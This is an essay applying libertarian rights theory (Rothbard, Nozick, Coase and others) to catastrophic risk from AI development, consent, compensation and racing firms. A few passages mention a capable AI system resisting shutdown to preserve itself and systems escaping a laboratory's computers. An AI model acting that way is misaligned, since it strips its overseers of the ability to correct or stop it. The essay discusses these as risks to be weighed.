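
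The non-aggression principle is applied to one act at a time, which makes accumulated risk awkward to handle. If a 2% risk is below the line, then none of the 35 releases is aggression, though together they would more likely than not kill everyone. If the line applies to the running total, the twentieth release might be aggression when the first was not, even if the two were identical.

It also seems odd to use anyone's Faust parameter to settle a question of rights. Aaronson's willingness to accept a certain risk does not permit a developer to impose that risk on a neighbour who would accept only one chance in a million. Nozick's rule of compensation was an attempt to avoid choosing between allowing such risks and forbidding them.

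### When many firms each add a little

Suppose five firms each add a 2% risk of an AI catastrophe, for a total of a little under 10%. Rothbard's rules for air pollution suggest how one of his followers would decide who the aggressor is. According to the abstract of *Law, property rights, and air pollution*, the plaintiff must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that this defendant's actions caused the injury, and there is no vicarious liability (liability for a wrong that someone else committed). Under these rules, a court could identify the airline responsible after a plane has fallen on a house, but it couldn't identify an aggressor before any plane falls. After an AI catastrophe, there might be no court to apply the rules.

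If exposing people to a 2% risk is aggression, the number of firms hardly matters, since each can answer for its own 2%. Blame is harder to assign when the firms increase the danger together. A new competitor may lead the others to hurry and cut back on testing, so that most of the danger it adds comes through its rivals' decisions. Rothbard gives the example of a man named Green who urges a crowd to burn, loot and kill, which the crowd then does. He holds that Green is not responsible, because everyone in the crowd was free to ignore him. By the same reasoning, a firm that starts a race is not responsible for its rivals' haste. Rothbard would blame Green if he had planned the riot with the others, but competing firms usually haven't planned the race together.

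Firms may also argue that if they stopped, someone less careful would take their place. Block uses a related example to separate law from morality. A libertarian enlists as a guard in a Nazi concentration camp, where each guard normally murders 100 prisoners a day, and he kills only 90. Block calls him a hero, but says that a libertarian court would still convict him of murder, and that only the forgiveness of his victims' heirs could save him from execution. AI developers, unlike the guard, do not kill on purpose, so the cases are far apart. But if building dangerous AI were aggression, Block's reasoning would not excuse a developer on the grounds that its replacement would have been worse.

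### The neighbour with the strychnine

Another argument for restraint starts from self-defence. A woman overhears her neighbour telling a friend that he means to poison her. She sees a container of strychnine arrive at his house, then finds his diary, which has notes on her schedule and the best time to get at her food. He hasn't been near her kitchen yet. Almost everyone would agree that she may take her evidence to the police, and that a court may have him arrested.

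In another version of the case, the neighbour piles dynamite along the edge of his own land, as close to the woman's house as he can get it, and lays a fuse, but says he just likes the look of it. In a further version, he wishes her well and is building a nuclear reactor at home out of scientific curiosity, with much more confidence in his own skill than any outsider would have. The argument is that if a reasonable person would conclude that the reactor will quite probably kill her, she has as good a claim to protection from him as from the poisoner. An AI developer is then in the same position as the man with the reactor, except that the developer endangers everyone.

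"Force" in this argument means lawful restraint, such as an injunction or an order from a public authority. The argument does not justify anyone in attacking a laboratory. Libertarians have their own reasons to insist on this limit. Rothbard allows people to have others defend them, but he would try police as criminals if they used force on a suspect who turned out to be innocent. According to the Mises Institute, he also held that coercion is permissible only against an aggressor whose guilt has been proved in court or in arbitration. Because the danger from AI is so disputed, some impartial body has to hear the evidence.

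The argument is weakest where it moves from a neighbour who wants to hurt her to one who doesn't. In his article on air pollution, Rothbard quotes the legal theorist Randy Barnett, who would permit force only against an overt act that goes beyond "mere preparation". The act must also be more than "risky", and whoever commits it must have the "specific intent to commit a crime". The poisoner has that intent, though he has arguably only prepared. The man with the reactor lacks it however far he gets, and so does an AI developer. So if Barnett is right, the argument fails once the neighbour means no harm, well before it reaches AI.

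But the same article contains a case that supports the opposite conclusion. Jones attacks Smith, and Smith fires back in self-defence, misses, and hits a bystander named Brown. Courts have excused people like Smith if they acted reasonably. Rothbard does not, because he believes in strict liability, under which a person must pay for the injury he causes even if he was careful and meant no harm. In his view Smith has committed aggression against Brown, "albeit unintentionally". Rothbard adds that Brown, had he been quick enough, would surely have been entitled to shoot Smith in self-defence.

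If Brown may shoot a man who means him no harm, intent to harm cannot be a requirement for defensive force, and Barnett's rule is too strict. A Rothbardian might reply that Brown is about to be hit by a bullet, while the woman next to the reactor faces a harm that may never happen. That distinction is fair, but it depends on how immediate the danger is, not on intent. Good intentions would therefore not excuse AI developers, though they could still argue that the danger from their work is remote.

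Intent also matters in practice, because a malicious neighbour is more dangerous than a careless one, even when both start with the same chance of killing someone. The poisoner will buy another dose if he spills the first, while the man who built the reactor will try to shut it down if it overheats. Like the reactor's builder, an AI developer would presumably try to shut down a system that went wrong. But Häggström describes a widely discussed thesis that a sufficiently capable system would try to preserve itself and acquire resources whatever its final goal was. Such a system would resist being shut down, which would make it more like the poisoner.

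The argument also relies heavily on what a reasonable person would believe, a standard that Rothbard rejected as vague and subjective but that the Blocks use when they discuss bombs and planes. For reactors, a respected body of inspectors could make the standard more definite, because a sensible neighbour would defer to experts who had condemned some projects and approved others that then ran safely. AI experts, however, disagree about both the danger and the precautions.

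Some libertarians might support restraining an AI developer even if the developer is not an aggressor. Smith says that in an emergency an act of aggression, such as stealing food to survive, can be morally justified and still be unjust. Block once considered a case in which all-powerful Martians would blow up the Earth if people adopted various libertarian policies. As Econlib (2010) recounts, he was unwilling to let the Earth be destroyed, and proposed that libertarianism is a theory of whom to punish for breaking the non-aggression principle. On a view like this, a government could be right to halt an AI project and still owe the company compensation.

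### Four things a developer might do

How a libertarian applies the principle also depends on what the developer does. Suppose it only publishes a paper describing a cheaper way to train powerful models. If Green may urge a mob to burn and loot, a scientist may certainly explain a method that readers are free to ignore. Smith would see no threat in it either. Lester could in theory count it as an imposed risk, but he would have to weigh that risk against what a ban would impose on the author and readers. Publication is therefore the hardest of the four acts to call aggression.

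Next, the company trains a model on its own machines. Rothbard thinks that possessing a weapon is not in itself an assault, and training looks like possession at most. The Blocks discuss a nuclear bomb whose trigger is a mile away from the rest, then move the trigger to a hundred yards, ten feet and finally a millimetre. At a millimetre a sneeze might set the bomb off, but even a mile would not delay a determined murderer for long, and a law against owning the parts would end up banning stocks of copper and zinc. They admit to having no exact answer and leave the matter to context and the "reasonable man". Training runs form a similar series, from small models that could hurt nobody to systems that might escape the laboratory's computers by themselves. Once a system can do that, the danger begins during training and should count as immediate even before the release.

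Releasing a model is clearly an overt act. If a customer then uses the model to build a weapon, the customer is the aggressor under Rothbard's reasoning about Green. If the model does the damage on its own, strict liability suggests that the developer is responsible.

Häggström compares OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023 with the first nuclear test in July 1945. Before the test, physicists studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They concluded that this was very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable of" replicating itself and gathering resources, and that more research was needed. The test and the release both went ahead, and neither caused a catastrophe. Barnett's rule would clear the physicists because they did not intend to ignite the atmosphere. A problem with the rule is that it would also have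 cleared them if they had thought the chance was one in ten.

In the last case, a company's own safety staff tell the board that the next model has a serious chance of killing everyone, and the board decides to continue. Physically, the company is doing what it did before the warning. Strict liability takes no account of what the board knew, and the board still has no specific intent to kill, because knowing that one might kill people is different from trying to. On Rothbard's account, then, the warning changes very little except the evidence.

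It matters much more to anyone who asks what a reasonable person would believe. In the reactor story, this is like the man's own assistant coming to the fence and telling the woman to leave. The assistant could be wrong, and if any employee's alarm had to stop a project, every employee would have a veto. A court might sensibly start by ordering the company to hand over its safety tests and its staff to testify. But Rothbard would abolish the subpoena, because he thinks it is wrong to force anyone to give evidence, including a defendant who has not been convicted. The woman would have to prove her case beyond a reasonable doubt using whatever the assistant chose to tell her.

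## Prohibition, compensation and consent: Nozick's account of risk

Rothbard's followers judge a danger by asking whether somebody has begun an attack. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, starts from similar rights but treats risk as a separate problem, and admits that risky actions "pose serious problems for a natural-rights position". He imagines a region without a government, where most people pay one large firm to protect them. A few independents catch and punish wrongdoers themselves, some by unreliable methods such as consulting tea leaves. To decide whether the firm may stop such a person before he punishes somebody innocent, Nozick has to work out when anyone may forbid a risk.

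Nozick considers a rule that forbids every boundary crossing without the victim's permission, and another that permits any crossing as long as the victim is compensated by the person who crosses. He defines full compensation as enough to leave the victim no worse off than if the crossing had never happened. He assumes that victims take reasonable precautions, so nobody can increase the compensation owed by refusing to limit the damage.

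### Why not let people cross and pay?

Nozick objects to a general rule of "cross and pay" partly because it divides the gains unfairly. Suppose a company would pay up to $100 to run a risky experiment near a woman's house, and she would put up with it for $40. If the company has to ask her first, they will settle on a price between those figures. If it may go ahead and compensate her afterwards, it pays $40 and keeps the other $60. Nozick knows of no theory that determines the fair price, but he sees no reason why the buyer should always get the lowest one. He thinks the only accurate way to find out what price they would agree on is to let them negotiate.

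An AI company that endangers strangers and offers to repair any damage is taking the $40 price without their consent. The strangers could fairly complain about this even if the company were honest and the damage repairable. The company might answer that everybody will share in the wealth AI creates, but nobody has bargained over the shares, so we can't know whether they match what people would have demanded.

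His other main objection is about fear. A man who hears that someone slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think the victim was lucky. But if a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm next month, and I'll give you $2,000 if I do," he will spend the month afraid. The stranger can compensate his victim for the fear as well as the injury. But if such attacks were allowed, many people who were never attacked would also be afraid, and nobody would compensate them. Nozick concludes that a community may forbid acts of this kind even if everyone who is attacked gets full compensation. He doesn't think people would spend a month dreading that someone might take their car and pay for it, so this argument gives no reason to forbid that.

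Nozick's argument relies on fear, which is a poor guide to danger. The argument seems to fit AI because a company that says its work might kill everyone frightens people, and it could hardly afford to pay them all. But some people are not afraid of AI, and Nozick notes that a low enough probability may cause no fear. A company could therefore escape the argument by working in secret or by reassuring the public. In a footnote, Nozick wonders whether someone who imposes a risk might hand out tranquillisers instead of money. An advertising campaign would calm people for less money, without reducing the danger.

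People are also afraid of things that threaten nobody's rights. Nozick partly guards against banning such things by holding that upsetting others is never enough to justify a ban. The act must also threaten to cross their boundaries, which an AI that might kill people does, but not one that only takes their customers. He also admits that fear doesn't explain very deeply why assault is wrong if people who grew up among random assaults would learn not to mind them.

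Nozick has reasons besides fear for prohibiting risky acts. A man who judges guilt by reading tea leaves, and punishes somebody only once in ten years, will frighten hardly anyone, but Nozick still thinks that others may stop him. He also objects that letting people cross others' boundaries if they pay compensation uses people as means, and that those who cross cannot be sure they will be able to pay. Both objections apply to an AI developer whether or not the public is worried.

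### If nobody survives to collect

Nobody can compensate the dead, so a rule that lets a company cross a boundary only if it compensates the victim in effect forbids the company from doing anything that kills. This would rule out railways, which sometimes kill strangers. Nozick therefore considers payment for the risk of death as well as for death itself.

A company could pay only the people it harms, or it could pay everyone it puts in danger. Nozick points out that people can convert either arrangement into the other. Those who receive money in advance can pool it and give it to whoever gets hurt. If the company pays only victims, a living person can sell the right to the payment his estate would receive. Suppose a chemical plant gives each of its neighbours one chance in 10,000 of dying, and owes $5 million to the estate of anyone it kills. Each neighbour then holds a claim with an expected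 value of $500. An investor who bought thousands of these claims might pay a little less than that for each, and the neighbours would have the money while they were still alive.

This doesn't work for extinction. If AI kills everybody, nobody will be left to collect the debt, pay it or enforce it, so a claim that falls due only then is worth nothing today. Pooling fails for the same reason. The developer can still pay everyone in advance, as Soares proposes, but Nozick expected even an ordinary scheme of that kind to have enormous transaction costs, because somebody would have to measure each risk and pay each person. Claims might keep some value if AI disempowered people without killing them, but only if the AI systems then in charge honoured old debts.

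### Why not require consent for everything?

A stricter rule would forbid every boundary crossing the victim had not agreed to beforehand. Nozick thinks this would make life very insecure, because people could be punished for accidents however careful they were. Even when someone acts deliberately, asking may be impossible or prohibitively expensive. The person affected might be spending six months in a monastery under a vow of silence, or a company might know that it will hurt someone in a large population but not whom. If an act has great benefits, enough to cover compensation, he is inclined to allow it provided the victims are compensated. But he does not think the difficulty of asking is a sufficient excuse, and he says that requiring "great enough" benefits helps little unless some institution decides which benefits qualify.

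Once risks count as crossings, the strict rule would forbid most of ordinary life, which is the problem Zwolinski raised. A Stockholm University text reports that Judith Jarvis Thomson, who invented the lace-maker example, concluded that there must be a threshold.

Nozick looked for a threshold of risk above which acts should be forbidden, but didn't find one. A natural rule would forbid any act whose expected harm (the probability of the harm multiplied by its size) exceeds a fixed amount. Natural-rights theorists hold that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so the fixed amount can't be more than a penny. If a life is worth $10 million, an act with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone has an expected harm of a penny, so the rule would forbid even driving to the shops.

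Nozick suspected that it was a mistake to look for a probability threshold, and that a better theory would begin with some other feature of risky acts. *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* makes a start on such a theory, because a standard of normalcy could rule out a developer's conduct without an estimate of how probable a disaster is.

Nozick also discusses acts that are tolerable one at a time but dangerous together. He points out that a railway may expose a passer-by to as much danger as forced Russian roulette with a very large number of chambers. People allow the railway because they value it, so somebody has to decide which activities are valuable enough to keep. Without a government, nobody has the right to choose who must stop. The people creating the danger could agree to share out a limited number of permits, perhaps at random, but each would do better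 to stay out and carry on while the others cut back. AI companies are in much the same position. Each can say that the total risk would be acceptable if its rivals stopped, and on Nozick's theory a protection firm has no more right to choose among them than its individual clients do.

### What the public would owe the developer

When people forbid a risky activity, they also restrain some who would never have hurt anyone. An epileptic, for example, might drive all his life without an accident. If others forbid him to drive for their own safety, he has to pay for taxis, and Nozick thinks that they should cover the cost. Under his principle of compensation, people may forbid an activity that only might harm them, but must compensate those whom the ban disadvantages.

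Nozick's example of a manufacturer suggests that an AI company could not recover its lost profits in this way. The manufacturer wants to use a very efficient process that is harmless if all goes well and dangerous if it doesn't. Nozick asks whether the people living near the factory must make up his losses if they stop him, and answers, "Surely not." He uses "disadvantage" to mean falling below the normal situation, which is different from ending up with less than one would otherwise have had. The epileptic is disadvantaged because almost everyone else drives, whereas the manufacturer has lost his most profitable option but can still run an ordinary factory.

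Suppose a court forbids a company to train more powerful models, and the company loses $50 billion in expected profits. If it may still sell its existing models and write other software, Nozick's principle seems to entitle it to no compensation. Nozick does allow that someone who has no other way to earn a living may deserve compensation. An engineer who could work only on dangerous AI would therefore have a claim, but only to a normal living, not to a salary at a leading laboratory. Patients whom the forbidden AI would have cured get nothing, because the principle covers only those whose own activities are forbidden. This seems a serious gap, since the patients may well lose more than the company.

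The company could also argue that training a very powerful model is a normal activity because it is a way of making software. Nozick concedes that almost any act can be described in ordinary terms. Russian roulette is a dangerous way of having fun, and the manufacturer's process is a dangerous way of earning a living. Partly to avoid such arguments, he stopped asking whether the activity was normal and asked instead whether prohibiting it disadvantaged the person, though he admits that he left the principle rather fuzzy.

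On Nozick's account, the company could not name its own price for stopping, because buying relief from a threat differs from buying a benefit. Unlike a baker's customer, a blackmailer's victim is no better off than if the other party had never existed, so the blackmailer may charge only for what he gives up by keeping quiet. An author who leaves a scandal out of a book may ask only for the lost royalties, even if the person involved would pay ten times as much. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that started a dangerous project only in order to be paid to stop could charge nothing. A laboratory that had good reasons for the project could ask for compensation for the disadvantages of stopping, but not for a share of what survival is worth to everyone else.

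The libertarian philosopher Eric Mack, writing for Libertarianism.org on the fiftieth anniversary of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, finds three levels of risk in Nozick's theory. People have to put up with very small risks, may stop medium ones if they pay compensation, and may stop very large ones without paying. Mack's example is a huge dead tree on a neighbour's land that has a 10% chance of falling on your house in a storm. You may insist that the neighbour take it down, but you may have to pay some or all of the bill. If a 10% risk to one household is medium, a 10% risk to everybody alive ought to count as very large, and the public could stop it without paying. A one-in-a-million risk to everybody is harder to place, and the public might owe compensation for stopping it.

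It would then be hard to collect the money. Nozick expects people to refuse to pay for a ban that is worth less to them than it costs those it disadvantages. There would then be no ban, which he thinks is the right result. But a ban on dangerous AI protects everyone, including people who contribute nothing, so each person can let others pay. Nozick's minimal state can't make them contribute because, as Mack points out, it sells protection to customers and doesn't tax anyone.

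In *Justifying the Minimal State, Part II*, a post on his blog Natural Rights Libertarian, Mark Friedman defends compulsory payment for national defence. He argues that deterring a nuclear attack protects people who refuse to pay as well as those who do, and that it is unfair to enjoy that protection at other people's expense. His argument would apply equally well to the cost of restraining an AI developer. Nozick would have resisted it, since he rejected a similar principle of fairness proposed by the legal philosopher Herbert Hart.

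### Rights that bend

Jared Warren, a Stanford philosopher sympathetic to Rothbard, argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* (2026) that by allowing all this, Nozick gave up natural rights as most libertarians understand them. Warren distinguishes three conceptions of rights. If rights are absolute, crossing a person's boundary is permissible only with his informed consent. Bounded absolute rights have exceptions when nobody can ask the person, when a moral catastrophe is imminent, or when a small crossing prevents another, as when a man running from an axe murderer cuts across a stranger's land. Restricted rights have further exceptions in ordinary circumstances. Warren classes the rights in Nozick's theory as restricted because of its rules about risk and compensation.

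The three conceptions lead to different conclusions about a law against dangerous AI training. Such a law uses force against a developer who has not consented to it, while the training might not cross anyone's boundary until a catastrophe happens. A believer in absolute rights would therefore probably have to allow the training. Someone who accepts bounded absolute rights could support the law if the catastrophe were imminent, but would have to decide how near it must be. Restricted rights would permit the law much earlier, but Warren thinks they would permit much else too.

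He takes this worry from Rothbard, who wrote that once people may use force against an activity because it is "risky", "the sky is the limit". Warren is particularly troubled that Nozick lets the protection firm forbid methods it has too little information about, as well as those it knows to be risky. Almost anything new could fail that test, and AI certainly could. Häggström wants to apply a very similar test to AI, since he holds that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

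The rule about missing information also has a milder use: as Mack reads Nozick, the dominant firm may inspect its rivals' procedures and treat a rival that refuses as too dangerous. In the case of AI, this would let a court demand a developer's safety tests, which Rothbard's ban on subpoenas would prevent. But in Nozick's theory every firm has the same right to inspect every other, and the dominant firm prevails only because it is the strongest. A developer could reply that it has as much right to judge the regulator's methods as the regulator has to judge the developer's.

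Warren also doubts that anyone can say what compensation is just when the recipient hasn't agreed to it, because market prices come from voluntary exchange and no such exchange has taken place. Nozick even treats an offer of compensation as sufficient when the recipient refuses it. Warren's doubt is a strong objection to any payment for the risk of extinction. There is no market in which people sell the right to end the human race, so an official would have to make up the figure.

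Warren would replace rules about risk with the everyday idea of an aggressive action. An armed robber trying to enter a house has begun such an action, but known robbers meeting for pizza have not, even though their meeting makes a robbery more likely. He refuses to define the idea by a threshold of probability. But he concedes in a footnote that it "would not obviously handle" bans on drunk driving and dangerous science experiments. Training an untested AI system is much more like a dangerous experiment than a burglary, so his proposal gives no clear answer about whether to prohibit it.

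Anyone who wants to keep drunk drivers off the road needs some rule about risk, and will face the difficulties that Nozick could not resolve. Warren is probably right that the rights Nozick describes are not absolute, but people probably could not live with rights that were. Robert Paul Wolff, a left-wing anarchist whom Warren quotes, said that such rights would turn people into "morally musclebound rights freaks", unable to act for fear of encroaching on one another.

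In a passage that Natural Rights Libertarian quotes, Mack proposes a principled way to limit rights, which he calls the "anti-paralysis" postulate. Under this postulate, a right should not be defined so that it would systematically stop people from exercising their rights or from living the lives those rights protect. A right against every trivial risk would restrict everyone's freedom, so nobody has that right. This argument rests on the purpose of rights and doesn't require adding up gains and losses, so it partly answers Warren's charge that exceptions like Nozick's are arbitrary.

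The postulate helps AI developers less than it helps drivers. If people had a right that nobody take a one-in-fifty chance of killing them all, it would restrain only a few companies and leave almost everyone else free to go about their business. The developers could object that any invention might turn out to be deadly, so such a right would paralyse science. That objection is persuasive against a rule that forbids every unknown risk, but much weaker against one that applies only where there is good evidence of a large risk.

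Mack also holds that when a state crosses people's boundaries for their protection, it should compensate them by preventing other crossings. If AI developers had to meet the same standard, they couldn't justify the risk by promising to cure cancer, because cancer isn't a rights violation, though they could point to AI that prevents murders or wars. Many readers will find that distinction strange, since a cure for cancer would save far more lives than most crime prevention.

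### Asking before the jump

Nozick was mostly concerned with what people may do without asking, whereas Häggström opens his essay with a taxi driver who asks first. You are in the taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver suggests jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and you would of course say no.

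Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding in 2025 whether to release GPT-5. He notes that the probability is known for the taxi but not for the model, that the model could do far more good than saving five minutes but puts eight billion lives at stake instead of four, and that the driver asks his passengers while Altman has asked hardly anybody. Häggström thinks all these differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver.

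The second of them is less clear than he suggests, because a larger benefit can justify a larger risk. If one passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the canal, she might beg the driver to jump it. Her healthy sister might still refuse. The driver could let the sister out first, but people who don't want to take a chance on AI have no way to avoid the risk.

In medicine, informed consent lets a patient refuse treatment. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson doubts that this can work for large projects. As Häggström reports the argument, if everyone affected has a veto, nobody will ever build anything that affects many people. But if some people have no veto, they can't opt out, so they haven't given informed consent. Häggström accepts that the medical notion doesn't fit and asks instead for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is central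 to the campaigns and voters understand it. In 2025, he wrote that neither condition had been met.

Hansson's dilemma is less severe if the veto covers only projects with a substantial chance of killing everyone. Dams, vaccines and railways could then go ahead without unanimous consent. But any one of eight billion people could still block an AI project that everyone else wanted, or hold out for an enormous payment. A universal veto would therefore be a ban on such projects in practice, and its supporters ought to defend it as a ban.

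### Substitutes for a yes

A developer might say that people tacitly consent to the risk by using AI products or by continuing to live in countries that permit them. A diner who orders a meal tacitly agrees to pay for it, but he could have avoided the bill by eating at home. Someone who stops using chatbots or emigrates is in as much danger from AI as before. People who pay for AI help with their emails haven't agreed to the training of much more powerful systems, even if their money funds it.

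The developer might claim instead that people would consent if they understood what AI could do for them. Warren accepts hypothetical consent only when nobody can get a real answer. A doctor on a plane may treat a passenger who has passed out, because he would almost certainly want treatment. If he were awake and refused, the doctor couldn't overrule him by claiming that he would have agreed if he were better informed. Most adults can answer questions about AI, and many would presumably attach conditions to their consent, such as more testing or a slower pace. Developers can't claim hypothetical consent while ignoring those conditions.

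Nozick denies that a majority vote could give a group any new right over those who disagree, because no individual has a right to do something on condition that 51% or 85% of other people approve. If two of the three passengers vote to jump the bridge, the driver still may not jump with the third on board. Classical liberals accept democratic government, so they will give more weight to a vote. But they too tend to hold that no majority may override certain rights, and voters in one country can hardly consent for people in another.

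A vote to stop a project is easier for Nozick's followers to accept than a vote to allow it. If the risk is large enough, each person already has the right to prevent it without the majority's permission, and those who vote to stop the project are exercising that right together. To proceed after a vote to allow it, a developer would need someone entitled to accept the risk on behalf of those who voted no.

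Some dangers may need no consent because everyone imposes them on everyone else. Nozick takes this idea from the legal scholar Charles Fried, who suggested that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death in pursuit of their own ends. For example, a man who drives to work and a neighbour who drives to the beach endanger each other, but both prefer this to a world where neither may drive.

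AI doesn't fit Fried's scheme very well. A few companies create the danger, and a farmer in Kenya has no comparable risk to impose on them in return. People in Fried's scheme exchange the freedom to impose risks that each would accept for his own purposes, so it isn't enough for the companies to say that she will share in the benefits. Hardly anyone would accept a 2% chance of killing their whole family for an ordinary purpose such as getting to work.

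### Children and people not yet born

Nozick saw a flaw in Fried's arrangement even for ordinary dangers. Children who die in road accidents never had the chance to drive, so they bore the risk without getting the corresponding freedom. It doesn't help them much that every adult once faced the same danger, or that surviving children will be able to impose it on the next generation.

Since young children cannot consent, adults usually decide for them. A parent may agree to a dangerous operation on a daughter for her own good, but may not endanger her to benefit strangers. An eighty-year-old with cancer might accept a 5% chance of disaster from AI for a cure this year. A healthy six-year-old could wait thirty years for the same cure, while researchers worked on making AI safer, and still have most of her adult life ahead of her. A guardian who cared only about her should therefore refuse the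 risk unless waiting were dangerous too, as Aaronson thinks it may be. Guardians would disagree about that, and if each had a veto, Hansson's dilemma would return.

Hypothetical consent seems most suitable for people who don't exist yet, because they can't be asked. Warren remarks that it would be strange to say that parents violate their children's rights by having them without permission. But using hypothetical consent to justify a risk of extinction is a problem, because future people will be born only if the gamble succeeds, and they will then be glad that someone took it. Almost any gamble with extinction, however reckless, would pass this test.

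A trustee could avoid the problem by counting the future lives that would be lost if humanity ended. A rights theorist will ask whose rights that loss would violate, and it is hard to name anyone. Häggström has some sympathy with arguments from future generations, but considers them an impractical detour when AI may threaten his readers and their families within a few years. That is good advice for anyone addressing libertarians, who will more readily accept that a living person has a right not to be killed.

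If AI disempowers humanity without killing it, people will still be born afterwards, and they will have a complaint. A trustee could object on their behalf today, as a child's trustee can object to someone squandering the child's inheritance. But people now alive would have to choose the trustee, and those born later could not dismiss a trustee who had served them badly.

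## Externalities and Coase: why the affected cannot bargain

Nozick thought only negotiation could show what price people would accept for bearing a risk. Economists have worked out when such negotiations succeed. Their answer matters most to consequentialist libertarians, who grant that external costs exist but ask why a developer and the people it endangers can't negotiate a settlement.

In *The Economics of Welfare*, Arthur Pigou distinguished what an investment yields to the investor from what it yields to society. The two differ when a firm injures outsiders who have no way to make it compensate them. Since the firm ignores those injuries, it produces too much. A Pigouvian tax corrects this by charging the firm an amount equal to the external cost. If each ton of steel does $30 of damage to the neighbours' health and property, a tax of $30 a ton gives the owner a reason not to produce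 any ton that would earn less than $30 in profit before the tax.

In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) consider taxing AI for harms that include systemic risks from rapid development at the frontier. The difficulties they identify include measurement and leakage, which happens when an activity moves to places that don't tax it. Measurement is especially hard for a catastrophe, because AI experts easily disagree tenfold about its probability and must therefore disagree by as much about the tax.

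In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) argued that economists in Pigou's tradition were wrong to ask how to restrain a firm that does harm, because restraining the firm harms it too. In his example, a confectioner's noisy machines disturbed a doctor at work. A court could protect the doctor only by harming the confectioner, and Coase thought the aim should be "to avoid the more serious harm". By the same reasoning, stopping a dangerous AI project harms its developer and any patients the AI would have cured.

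### The rancher and the farmer

Coase's best-known example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbouring farm. The first steer destroys $1 worth of crops a year, the second another $2 and the third another $3. A fence would cost $9 a year, which is more than the damage from all three. Suppose each steer earns the rancher $2.50 a year, and he has room for three.

If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, he will keep two steers, because the third would earn him $2.50 and cost him $3 in crop damage. If the law lets cattle roam, he will want to keep all three, but the farmer would pay up to $3 to be rid of the third, and the rancher would accept anything over $2.50. They might settle on $2.75. The farmer won't buy out the second steer, because it destroys only $2 worth of crops and earns the rancher $2.50. So the rancher again keeps two.

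The law greatly affects who ends up with the money. When the rancher is liable, he clears $2 and the farmer loses nothing. When he isn't, he clears $7.75 and the farmer loses $5.75. But the herd is the same size and the two men's combined gain is $2 in both cases. Under the Coase theorem, which generalizes this result, the parties will reach the efficient outcome whoever holds the right, as long as it is clear who holds it and bargaining costs nothing.

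Rothbard's followers would say that the cattle are trespassing, whatever the beef is worth. For everyone else, the theorem is a reason to ask what prevents a bargain before calling for a tax or a ban. Coase called the assumption of costless bargaining "very unrealistic" and spent much of his article on what happens when bargaining has costs.

### What cheaper bargaining could fix

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, the legal scholars Calabresi and Melamed (1972) point out that "no transaction costs" has to mean perfect knowledge and no obstacles of any kind to a deal, which makes the Coase theorem true by definition. For AI it is more useful to ask which obstacles would disappear if people could find one another, talk and sign contracts for free.

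Software may eventually remove one obstacle to bargaining, the number of people involved. If eight billion people replace the farmer, somebody has to find them all, explain the offer, negotiate, draw up the contracts and check that the developer keeps to them. At $5 a person, this would cost $40 billion before anyone was paid. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by economists, predicts that AI agents will dramatically reduce transaction costs by searching and negotiating for their users. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, imagines a delivery truck's agent paying a fee to drive down a street where a child has asthma, and the agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition against a polluter in a nanosecond.

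Holdouts are harder to deal with. Calabresi and Melamed describe a tract of land with 1,000 owners, each of whom values their parcel at $8,000, or $8 million in total. A nearby town would pay $10 million to turn the tract into a park. Everyone could gain from the sale, but if enough owners demand more than $10,000 in the hope of capturing the $2 million surplus, the total price will exceed what the town will pay and the sale will fail. If a deal needs the consent of everyone alive, a single person can block it.

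Krier proposes a bargaining club in which each owner privately states a minimum price and software turns the answers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Asking for too much could prevent the deal and wouldn't raise the owner's payment. Owners who persistently name enormous prices might have to pay a regular tax on the value they claim. This could work for a view or a quiet street, but if people were selling their safety, the tax would penalise them for putting a high value on their lives.

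Krier's club also would not help with someone who sincerely refuses. If a mother would not accept a 2% chance of her children's deaths for any amount of money, bargaining has worked even though it ends in her refusal. But nobody can distinguish her from someone who says the same thing to get a higher payment.

### What would remain if talk were free

If developers have the right to proceed, the public must pay them to stop, and each person can leave the paying to others. The town in Calabresi and Melamed's example has this problem too, since some of its citizens will say that the park is worth nothing to them. But a town can fence a park and charge for entry. Libertarians often recommend private ownership for similar reasons. Volokh's example is a common pasture, which herders overgraze until an owner can keep them out. Nobody can limit human survival to those who paid for it. People can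 make pledges that fall due only if enough others pledge, but this works best in small groups, where any one pledge may decide the result.

Even if the public raised the money, it might not know whom to pay. Coase noticed that a rancher could add cattle just so that the farmer would pay him to remove them. He treated this as a manoeuvre before the final agreement, which is reasonable when there is one rancher. With AI there might be no final agreement, because if the public paid five companies to stop, a sixth could start up and ask to be paid too.

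The developers could also bargain with one another, and they have a reason to, because a catastrophe would kill them too. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this shared danger won't make them stop, however large it is. Suppose that two companies are racing, that the first to launch gains 100 if all goes well and the second gains nothing, and that a launch has a 10% chance of a catastrophe in which each loses 2,000. A company that launches first can expect 90 minus 200, or −110. If it waits and its rival launches, it can expect −200. Launching is therefore better by 90, although both companies would prefer that neither launched. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the figures would be −1,910 and −2,000, and the advantage of going first would still be 90. The loss from the catastrophe cancels out because the company faces it whether it or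 its rival launches first.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, were more hopeful, and listed large shared losses among the factors that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. The two views are compatible, because Tan assumes that the race has already begun and the rival will launch anyway. If each company could count on the other to stop, both would rather stop, so they would probably sign an enforceable contract if they could.

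A larger number of companies might not be able to sustain an agreement to pause AI. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) examines a related case, in which firms that automate their work harm one another through the market for their products. It concludes that a coalition of all the firms would fall apart even if negotiation cost nothing, because each firm does better by automating no matter what the others do. A company that stayed out of a pause agreement would gain in the same way, as it would under Nozick's system of permits. Preventing this would require enforcing the agreement on companies that never signed it, so it would no longer be a bargain.

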